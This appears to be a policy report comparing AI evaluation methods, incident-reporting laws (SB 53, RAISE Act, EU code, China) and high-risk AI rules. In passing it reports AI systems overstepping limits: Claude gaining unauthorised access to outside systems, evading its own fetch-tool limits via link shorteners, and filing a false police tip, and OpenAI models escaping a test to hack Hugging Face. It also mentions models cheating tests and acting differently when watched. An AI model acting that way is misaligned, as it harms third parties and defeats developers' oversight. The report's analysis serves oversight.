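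The provider also tests refusals, using at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The subjects it should answer questions on include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't pass simply by making its model refuse anything political.

The standard covers training data too. Before collecting from a source, the provider must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

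An American official could learn almost nothing about a model's hacking or weapons abilities from a 90% pass rate under this standard. Before comparing results, two governments have to choose an ability that both want to measure.

### Why two institutes can score the same model differently

Two competent institutes can test the same model on the same questions and still report different scores. *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers most of the reasons.

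Two institutes can get different results from the same model because they use different prompts. A model may fail a task because of the prompt's wording and do well when the task is reworded. Evaluators can improve the wording and other settings to bring out what a model can do, which is called *elicitation*. An institute that spends a month on elicitation will probably report a higher score than one that spends an afternoon.

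Many models also have an adjustable *reasoning effort*, which controls how much they reason before answering. More effort generally raises scores and costs, especially in advanced mathematics. Results still vary somewhat when both institutes use identical settings. A model's "temperature" controls how random its word choice is. Evaluators can set it to zero and still get different answers, because the company running the model may process requests in different batches.

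The provider that runs a model can also affect its test results. Two providers may offer the same model but let it read different amounts of text at once, or store its parameters at different precision. Safeguards affect results too. Suppose one institute switches them off to measure what a model knows about dangerous chemistry, while another leaves them on and counts refusals as wrong answers. The first will report a high score and the second a low one. Both could be correct, since one measured knowledge and the other measured what an ordinary user would get.

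Institutes may then grade the same answers differently. For open-ended questions, evaluators often have another language model grade the answers using a *rubric*, a list of what an answer must contain at each score. A stricter rubric or a different grading model changes the total score.

The scoring rule can matter even more. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any single attempt, and that each institute gives it five independent attempts:

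- The average success rate is 30%.
- If one success in five attempts is enough, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.
- If the model must succeed in at least three of the five, the expected score is about 16%.

An official who saw only "83%" and "16%" would think that these were different models.

### When is a difference in scores real?

Chance also produces differences, particularly in short tests. Suppose that two institutes run independent tests of 100 questions each, and the model gets 60% in one and 68% in the other. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of the gap that chance alone would typically produce, is

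√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 percentage points. The observed gap of 8 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, whereas researchers usually want about 2 before they call a difference real. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +21 points. These results do not show that the model did better in the second test, though they don't show that the scores are equal either.

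More questions would help. With about 275 in each test, the same 8-point gap would just reach the usual standard for statistical significance. With 1,000 in each, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, and the gap would be hard to dismiss as chance.

The formula assumes independent runs. If both institutes used the same 100 questions, their governments could learn more by exchanging results for each question than by exchanging totals. Suppose the model passed eight questions in the second test that it had failed in the first, and its results on the other 92 were unchanged. If each of the eight were equally likely to change in either direction by chance, all eight would change in the same direction less than 1% of the time. If the model instead passed 20 questions it had failed before and failed 12 it had passed, the gap would still be eight points, but chance would be a reasonable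 explanation.

Pass marks are also unreliable for services close to the mark. A Chinese service whose true rate of acceptable answers was exactly 90% would miss the 90% pass mark in roughly half of its tests, however many questions the provider asked. Asking more questions only helps to classify services whose true rates are clearly above or below the mark.

### What the institutes agreed

The network's members first agreed on general principles in San Diego in December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. Evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and match the model's settings to the purpose of the test. They should check the quality of their work, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should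 also give uncertainty estimates and consider different languages and cultures.

None of this is very controversial, but members had not settled whether an evaluation should always start from a theory of how an ability could cause harm, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. They thought report templates would help but could not agree on how flexible to make them.

The American institute, CAISI, strongly influenced the result. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the preliminary consensus reflects much of CAISI's work, including its draft guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2. The July best-practice document also builds on that draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail. The United States has therefore helped write a public testing method for the network's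 ten members, although it keeps its own hacking tests secret.

### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

The guidance is for *third-party evaluators*, organisations that test models built by someone else. It covers existing automated tests, in which software or another model grades the answers.

An evaluator first states the purpose of the test, such as comparing several models or judging whether one could help hackers. The evaluator then precisely defines the ability to be measured, including what it leaves out. For example, the definition could be "answering graduate-level science questions" rather than "scientific knowledge", which is too vague to test. The evaluator then has to explain why the chosen tasks measure that ability.

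The second step is choosing a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions. The network advises evaluators to read some of the questions where they can and to record what the benchmark claims to measure. If every leading model scores near the top, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. A model may also have seen the questions during training, which would inflate its score, so it helps to keep some questions private. Automatic grading can also distort the choice of benchmark, because evaluators may favour abilities that are easy to grade by machine. The network wants evaluators to check a sample of automatic grades against human ones.

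The evaluator then writes a *protocol*, the full procedure for the test. The network says evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, with the same criteria and graders, but do not always have to use the same prompts. If the aim is to find out the most that each model can do, a prompt that works well for one model and badly for another would make the comparison unfair. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still use different prompts, as long as they recorded them.

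For elicitation, the evaluator should divide the questions into three separate groups:

1. A few questions, perhaps two to five, for exploring how the model behaves.
2. About 70–80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and settings.
3. The remaining 20–30% for the final score.

The evaluator must not look at the last group of questions while adjusting prompts, because the final score could then reflect prompts fitted to those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

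Splitting a 100-question benchmark this way would leave only 20 to 30 questions for the final score. With 25 questions and a score of 60%, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark would not need so many questions for tuning. With a small benchmark, an institute may have to choose between careful elicitation and a precise result.

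The network gives standard advice on code, which is to number each version, build the test from replaceable parts, and describe its known limits. It advises evaluators to start with a small run to catch errors before paying for a full one, and to keep complete logs of questions, answers and grades, together with the model version, provider and settings. These logs would make the question-by-question comparison possible, but the advice does not oblige anyone to share them.

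The last step, looking for faults, should continue throughout the test. A model may cheat by finding the answers online or by disabling the check that would have failed it. It may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators should report it if the model mentions this, but a model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed. A faulty setup on the provider's side can also weaken the model without anyone noticing, so the network suggests comparing early results with published scores. Reading transcripts helps with all of these problems, and software can search the transcripts when there are too many to read.

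### What the guidance leaves out

The exclusions cover much of what governments most want to know before a release. The network left out *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, and most of the special problems of testing agents. It also left out tests of *propensity*, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model may be able to deceive its users but almost never do so, and a capability score would not show how often it does.

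*Human uplift studies* are also missing. These measure whether people with access to a model do better at a task than people with, say, only an internet search. President Biden's 2023 order framed the danger from weapons in terms of this uplift. A model's good answers on a biology test are only indirect evidence of it.

Finally, the network excluded the interpretation of results. Two institutes could follow every step, agree on a score of 70%, and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. A government that wanted to rely on a foreign result would have to interpret the score itself.

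Members of the network have started to address some of these gaps. AISI reports that Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. France's institute has advised evaluators with little money to first ask which results would change a decision, and to start with light tests. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Joint testing exercises

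The network has also tried joint testing. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its abilities in several languages.

The second exercise examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property,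 and attempts to bypass safeguards. People and a language model graded the answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The teams also compared the automatic grader with human graders and found that its reliability varied. This makes comparisons harder, because a low safety score in Telugu, for example, could come from weak safeguards, a poor translation or inaccurate grading of Telugu. The teams concluded that translations needed to fit the local culture and that human graders needed clearer instructions.

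The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, while Britain's led on cybersecurity. The teams used tasks from public benchmarks and a mix of open and closed models. Their main aim was to improve testing methods rather than rank models, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). An agent can reach a correct final answer in a dangerous way, so testers also need to examine the steps it took.

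The Australian accounts do not list the United States among the participants in the second or third exercise.

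## What has to be reported when something goes wrong?

Testing before release misses some problems, so most frameworks also require developers to tell a government about some of those that emerge later. Deadlines range from one hour to 15 days. Definitions of an incident differ even more, and whether anyone has to report at all often depends on the definition.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
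|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Any developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York: RAISE Act | Any developer of a frontier model | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| EU: Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm |
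| China: cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | Usually the provincial cyberspace administration | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

### Four definitions

SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident". The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the model's parameters. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)
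- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A report can come before any harm only under the item on deception.

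New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is almost word for word the same. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 differed, covering theft of weights whenever the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even without an injury. Governor Hochul signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment brought key definitions into line with California's but kept a much shorter deadline.

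New York's reporting period can also start earlier than California's. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. On a cautious reading, whichever comes first starts the period, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion.

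Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law that also includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has borrowed California's definition, including its gaps, which suggests that this is already happening.

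The EU has two layers. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. (A separate article covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, whose providers report to national authorities.)

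The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for this duty. Signatories have two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must report once they reasonably suspect that their model caused the harm, even without proof, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI explains in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

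China regulates incidents mainly through cybersecurity law. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 grades risks but sets no reporting deadlines. The deadlines come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*, in effect since November 2025. These cover harm to networks, information systems and their data, whatever the cause, so they apply to an AI company just as they do to a bank. An operator grades each incident on a four-level scale and must report those that are at least "relatively major", the second-lowest level. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it causes a direct economic loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or involves the theft of "important data" in a way that seriously threatens national security or social stability.

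### One theft, four answers

Suppose a developer learns at 09:00 on a Monday that outsiders have copied the weights of a frontier model. The theft has not hurt anyone yet. Suppose also that all these rules apply to the developer and that this happens after the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Authority | Latest time for a report | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No duty | The theft must result in "death or bodily injury" |
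| New York's office | No duty | The same words |
| EU AI Office, if the developer signed the code | 09:00 on Saturday | The code names theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| EU AI Office, if it did not sign | Probably no duty | The AI Act's definition lists harms, and a breach alone is not one |
| China's provincial cyberspace administration | 13:00 on Monday, if the theft is at least "relatively major" | The size of the loss or the kind of data |
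| China's sector regulator and police, if the developer operates critical information infrastructure | 10:00 on Monday, on the same condition | The developer's status |

GCSP's commentary lists theft of model weights among the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 but omits the condition about injury. An official who drew up a crosswalk from that commentary would wrongly record that California and the EU agree on this point.

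The $1 billion threshold would not cover theft by humans, even though the weights of a leading model might well be worth that much and both state laws count intangible property. The loss has to come from an incident in which a frontier model itself did something on the list. If the outsiders had sent an unsupervised AI agent to steal the weights, a lawyer could argue that this was a cyberattack or theft by a model. The developer could reply that it still has its own copy and has lost nothing. A fall in the developer's stock market value would not count. New York's law excludes lost equity value, and according to a California State Assembly analysis, so does California's.

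Both states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Suppose investigators find on Monday afternoon that the thieves want the model for help with a nerve agent. The danger is imminent, but read literally, the rule does not yet apply, because the theft is not a critical safety incident until it has injured someone.

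If someone were injured, however, and the developer learned of it at 09:00 the following Monday, it would have to report to New York by 09:00 on Thursday and to California by the Tuesday of the week after next. If more people were in immediate danger, the 24-hour rule would require a warning by 09:00 on Tuesday.

In Europe, the duty to report stolen weights depends mostly on whether the developer has signed the code. The code expressly includes the copying of weights, whether by outsiders or by the model itself, among the incidents that must be reported within five days. A developer bound only by the AI Act could argue that a theft has not yet led to any of the harms the Act lists, though the AI Office might reply that the theft is itself serious harm to property. The Saturday deadline is a cautious reading of "five days". General EU rules on time limits leave out the day of the event and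 move a deadline that falls on a Saturday to the next working day, but it is unclear whether they apply to a voluntary code.

In China, the answer depends on how the loss is valued. Training a frontier model costs far more than 5 million yuan, but copying the weights does not destroy them, so the *direct* loss is hard to determine. The weights might also count as important data. A company with four hours to decide will probably report first and settle the incident's grade later.

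So the same event must be reported within an hour, within five days, or not at all, depending on the government. If all these governments adopted a single deadline but kept their definitions, California and New York would still receive no report.

### What happens to a report

The two American forms are short. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it plainly, and states whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can file an amended report if it learns more.

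EU reports are longer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective action and the root cause. The developer updates the report every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final version within 60 days. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission has been able to respond with enforcement measures since 2 August 2026, including requests for information, access to the model and recalls.

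In China, a provincial office that receives a report of a major incident has one hour to pass it to the national administration. The operator must write a summary of the causes, response and lessons within 30 days of finishing its response. A separate 2017 national emergency plan for cybersecurity has four levels of response. At the highest level, a national headquarters takes charge and keeps staff on duty around the clock. In February 2025 the State Council also added AI safety to its general plan for national emergencies, which covers disasters and epidemics. China therefore has procedures for responding to an AI emergency, although most were written for network failures and attacks.

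California and New York focus on collecting information. Their offices must review developers' reports and may review those from the public, but the reporting provisions do not require them to order a repair or suspend a model. If a large frontier developer fails to report, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face these penalties.

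The public cannot obtain individual reports through either state's records law. Each state will publish an annual summary with anonymised totals, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Officials may share individual reports, but the wording of that permission is a problem for international cooperation. California officials may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, a list that omits foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", a term the law does not define, so it might be able to share one with the EU or South Korea.

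The annual summaries are easier to share. If California and the EU counted the same categories of incident, they could compare totals without revealing a company's secrets. But there are only a few frontier developers and perhaps very few qualifying incidents, so a total of one may still identify the company.

Each state can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer can then comply by following the federal requirements. In New York, the developer must also send the state a copy of each report. Neither state has a similar provision for foreign rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not satisfy either state's requirements.

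### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD has published the closest thing to an international incident form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria that governments can use for voluntary or compulsory reports. The framework supplements national systems, and each country decides how to respond to an incident.

The drafters started with 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others to fill gaps. The resulting 29 criteria cover the event, the harm, the people affected, the industry, the training data, the model and the system's task. Some fields take free text, but many are multiple choice, which makes answers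 from different countries easier to compare.

Seven criteria are compulsory:

1. Title.
2. Description of the incident.
3. How the AI system relates to the incident, for example as a direct cause or through human error.
4. Who is submitting the report.
5. Supporting material.
6. Severity.
7. Type of harm.

The framework makes the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it optional, even though the country where the incident happened was one of the ten recurring criteria. This makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since a passer-by hit by a delivery robot may not know which software it ran. But optional fields make it harder for governments to tell whether two reports describe the same event. An authority that uses the framework can make further fields compulsory, and most would need to.

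The framework distinguishes an *incident*, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, from a *hazard*, in which it "could plausibly lead" to harm. Both definitions cover the same harms: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The severity field has five levels, from lowest to highest: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster.

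The stolen weights would most naturally count as a serious hazard, since the thieves' use of the model could plausibly injure someone. This is open to some doubt, because the definition concerns what happens through the development, use or malfunction of AI, and the theft itself is an ordinary crime. The theft could also count as an incident, because the thieves violated intellectual property rights. Either way, the framework covers the event. The framework sets no deadline, because it specifies a format for data and does not require anyone to send any.

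The framework has seen modest use since then. The OECD planned to build it into its AI Incidents Monitor, which identifies incidents from news reports, and to test it there by letting outsiders submit incidents themselves. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk systems and said it wanted the guidance to fit with the OECD's framework. That would be a more significant use than the monitor, because companies would be legally required to fill in the form. It would still fall short of a shared database in which several governments enter the same seven fields.

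One entry in the monitor also shows the limits of relying on the press. The software-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations between April and July 2026 because of badly configured tests. Eight days after the entry's date, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. A government that used only the original entry would get both the number of incidents and the starting date wrong.

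### Do near misses count?

Most of what goes wrong with AI does little harm, but these events may be the best warning of worse ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

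In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the delay.

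None of the four behaviours clearly falls under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if every model involved counts as a frontier model. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. In the police case, Claude misled the police, but the state laws' item on deception covers only deception of the developer.

The link-shortener case comes closest to being reportable, because Claude got around a limit that its own developer had set. If the model disguised an address to do so, a regulator might call the technique deceptive. But the event would still need to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a shortened web address is poor evidence of that.

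Under the EU's code, the commands on the server could count as a cybersecurity breach, but probably not a serious one. The false tip might have infringed somebody's rights if it had named an innocent person and reached detectives, but as far as the published accounts show, it did neither. China's measures would not cover any of these cases unless the loss or the amount of data involved were much larger.

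The OECD's definitions fit the police case better. A false tip could plausibly waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at the wrong person, so it is arguably a hazard. But "plausibly" could cover an enormous number of events. Agents click many buttons, and clicking the wrong one on a hospital's website could plausibly hurt a patient.

More serious events can also fall outside the law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. SB 53 did not require a report of the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack is a stronger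 argument for amending the law than the police tip, because a model broke into another company's systems.

Making every unintended action reportable would be a mistake. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices, including how far a risk must have materialised and whether reporting is compulsory. A government could combine these two choices by requiring reports of unauthorised access to real systems, even without injury, and accepting voluntary, perhaps anonymous, reports of lesser events. California's SB 53 already encourages voluntary reports about models below its compute threshold, so the state could also encourage voluntary reports of near misses.

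### Would a common 72-hour window help?

GCSP's commentary proposes a standard definition of a critical AI safety incident and a common reporting deadline of about 72 hours. The definition would cover theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. In the Monday example, every government that adopted the proposal would hear about the theft by 09:00 on Thursday.

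Three days is a sensible deadline for reporting stolen weights. Thieves can copy a file to many places within hours, and after 15 days a government has little chance of containing it. An early report also gives other developers time to look for the same attack. A company that operates everywhere can build one deadline into its emergency plan more easily than four, although a developer subject to China's four-hour rule would still have to meet that rule.

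GCSP's further argument that 72 hours would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health is only partly right. European aviation rules use 72 hours, but the International Health Regulations give a state 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization after it assesses an event as a possible international emergency, and nuclear operators often have less. Practice in these industries is better evidence for fast reporting in general than for a 72-hour deadline.

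A bigger problem with the proposed definition is that "behaviour outside intended limits" would cover every case in Anthropic's October report, including the shortened links. A regulator could receive thousands of reports about trivial events and miss the one about stolen model weights.

Early reports are also more often wrong. In an invented example, a developer investigates 100 suspicious data transfers in a year, of which five are real thefts. After three days, its investigators have cleared 80 of the 95 innocent transfers. If the developer reports the 20 cases still open, five (25%) are real. After 15 days, the investigators have cleared 93, and five of the remaining seven (71%) are real. Waiting makes the reports more reliable but gives the thieves another 12 days in each of the five real cases.

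A false alarm wastes time and can cause other harm. Investigators may have to write reports when they should be securing the network. A leak could cause customers or investors to panic. An early guess that a foreign state was responsible could do real damage if the report reached that state through an official channel, such as one between the United States and China.

Raising the standard of belief would remove many of these false alarms. Under New York's rule, a developer with 20 open cases would report only those in which it had reached a reasonable belief, because suspicion alone does not start the clock. Two governments could both adopt "72 hours" and get very different numbers of reports if one counted from the first alert and the other from a confirmed finding. The definition should therefore state when the clock starts as well as the number of hours.

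Anthropic's security incidents show how long an accurate account can take. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems. It later found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A report within 72 hours of the first discovery would have been useful to the affected organisations, but it would have been incomplete.

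A reporting deadline also does nothing to speed up detection. The fourth case dated from January, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August, and a deadline counted from discovery would not have shortened those seven months. The EU's code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in news reports, research and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

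The best version of the proposal would have two stages. Within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that something has gone wrong, the developer would send a few lines stating what it thinks has happened, how confident it is, and who may be in danger. A fuller report would follow, with corrections. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 and a final report within a month. The most useful addition to a shared AI form might be a compulsory field, missing from the OECD's 29 criteria, with three options: suspected, confirmed and withdrawn.

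## What has to be disclosed about high-risk uses and safety practices?

Some AI transparency rules cover how AI is used, such as which systems affect decisions about people, who sells them and who runs them. Others cover how developers test and control the models they train. A government can have strict rules on one of these subjects and require almost nothing on the other.

A hypothetical hiring tool falls under both kinds of rule. A Dutch company sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows recruiters the five with the highest scores, though recruiters can overrule it. The software runs on a general-purpose model from a large American developer. The company wants to sell it in the EU, South Korea and China.

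### When is a hiring tool high-risk in Europe?

*Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the AI Act's main list of high-risk uses, which has eight areas, including education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

The Dutch tool clearly counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance classifies a nearly identical ranking tool as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a main input to their decisions. Some hiring software is exempt because it performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as scheduling interviews, checking a professional licence against an official register, or organising CVs into a searchable database.

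The same function can be high-risk in one setting and not in another. Software is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to recommend vacancies to a jobseeker, but not if the jobseeker uses it to rank vacancies and nobody else sees the results. The classification depends on who controls the software and what power they have over the person affected.

### What would Europe's database show?

Under the European Commission's *Article 49* text, a vendor must register a high-risk system from this list in an EU database before selling it. The form in the Commission's *Annex VIII* has 13 items, including the vendor's name, the system's name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is on sale, a declaration that it complies with the Act, and the instructions for use.

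The instructions may be the most useful item, because the AI Act requires them to state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Most entries must be public and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*, so a foreign government could download them without an agreement with the EU.

The form has no field for the underlying model, so someone who found the Dutch tool in the database might not be able to tell which developer's safety report to read. The public would also not learn which companies use the tool because, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only public bodies and those acting for them must register their use. A city council that used it would have to publish a summary of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. A private employer would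 have to tell applicants that it was using the tool on them, but would not have to tell the public.

Some information stays with the authorities. Police and migration systems are registered in a restricted section of the database, and safety systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally. Vendors of all high-risk systems must also keep detailed technical documentation that regulators can inspect. Regulators must protect any trade secrets and source code it contains.

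### What did the 2026 amendments change?

The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date for hiring tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, about three months after the final version was due.

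Systems already on sale when the high-risk requirements take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the Dutch company sells one copy of its tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers. The exemption has no end date for private customers, but vendors and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Tech Policy Press' *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warning that the exemption gives companies a reason to release their riskier systems early.

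For software built on a general-purpose model, the exemption may not last long. Vendors often switch to newer models, and a switch could plausibly count as a significant design change because it can alter every score. The amendments do not specify whether it does.

The Commission also wanted to stop requiring registration from vendors that consider their systems exempt from the high-risk rules. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, but civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole. The final law kept the requirement but shortened the form, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. If the Dutch company sold a version that only organised CVs, it would still have to name the exemption it relied on, but it would no longer have to publish a summary of its reasons. National authorities could still ask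 for its full assessment.

The starting date for registration is unclear. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, points out that the amendments did not postpone the separate article on registration, so the duty may have begun in August 2026, about a year before the database is due to open. It probably has not begun, because the registration article depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, and those do not apply until December 2027. Either way, vendors do not yet have a database to register in.

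A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's vendor on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The amendments strengthened this duty by naming AI models explicitly and adding fines. The American developer would therefore owe the Dutch company information that the public might never see.

The EU has extended its simplified documentation form to companies with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also dropped its plan for a compulsory template for monitoring AI systems after sale, and the Commission will instead publish a voluntary one by September 2027.

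### South Korea's "high-impact" AI

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a system is high-impact only if it is used in one of several specific areas. The law firm Shin & Kim gives recruitment and loan screening as examples.

The Korean list is similar to the EU's but not identical. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* names nuclear power, drinking water, medical devices, transport, and primary and secondary education among the areas in the official guideline. The EU's list covers education at all levels, so software that selects university students is high-risk in the EU but may not be high-impact in South Korea.

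A vendor that is unsure can use a formal confirmation procedure, in which the government may consult an expert committee. The Dutch company would have good reason to use it. Its tool is in a listed area, but the company could argue that the tool has little effect on applicants because a recruiter makes the final decision. A Korean official could accept that argument, although the European Commission rejects it in its own example.

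In South Korea, the vendor of a high-impact AI tool must tell users in advance that the tool uses high-impact AI. The vendor must also publish the main points of how it manages risk, explains results and protects users, though it can leave out trade secrets. South Korea has no public register like the EU's.

The advance notice may do little for job applicants, because the "user" of a hiring tool is probably the employer, which already knows it bought AI software. The Act has a separate term for people affected by a system, and the duty to give notice does not clearly extend to them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that critics also called the definition of high-risk AI too narrow when the government published its draft decree for implementing the Act.

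Foreign companies above certain thresholds need a domestic representative in South Korea, so Korean regulators would at least have someone to contact. According to Littler's *Understanding South Korea’s New AI Law*, one threshold is annual sales in South Korea of 10 billion won (about $6.9 million).

### China's registers and labels

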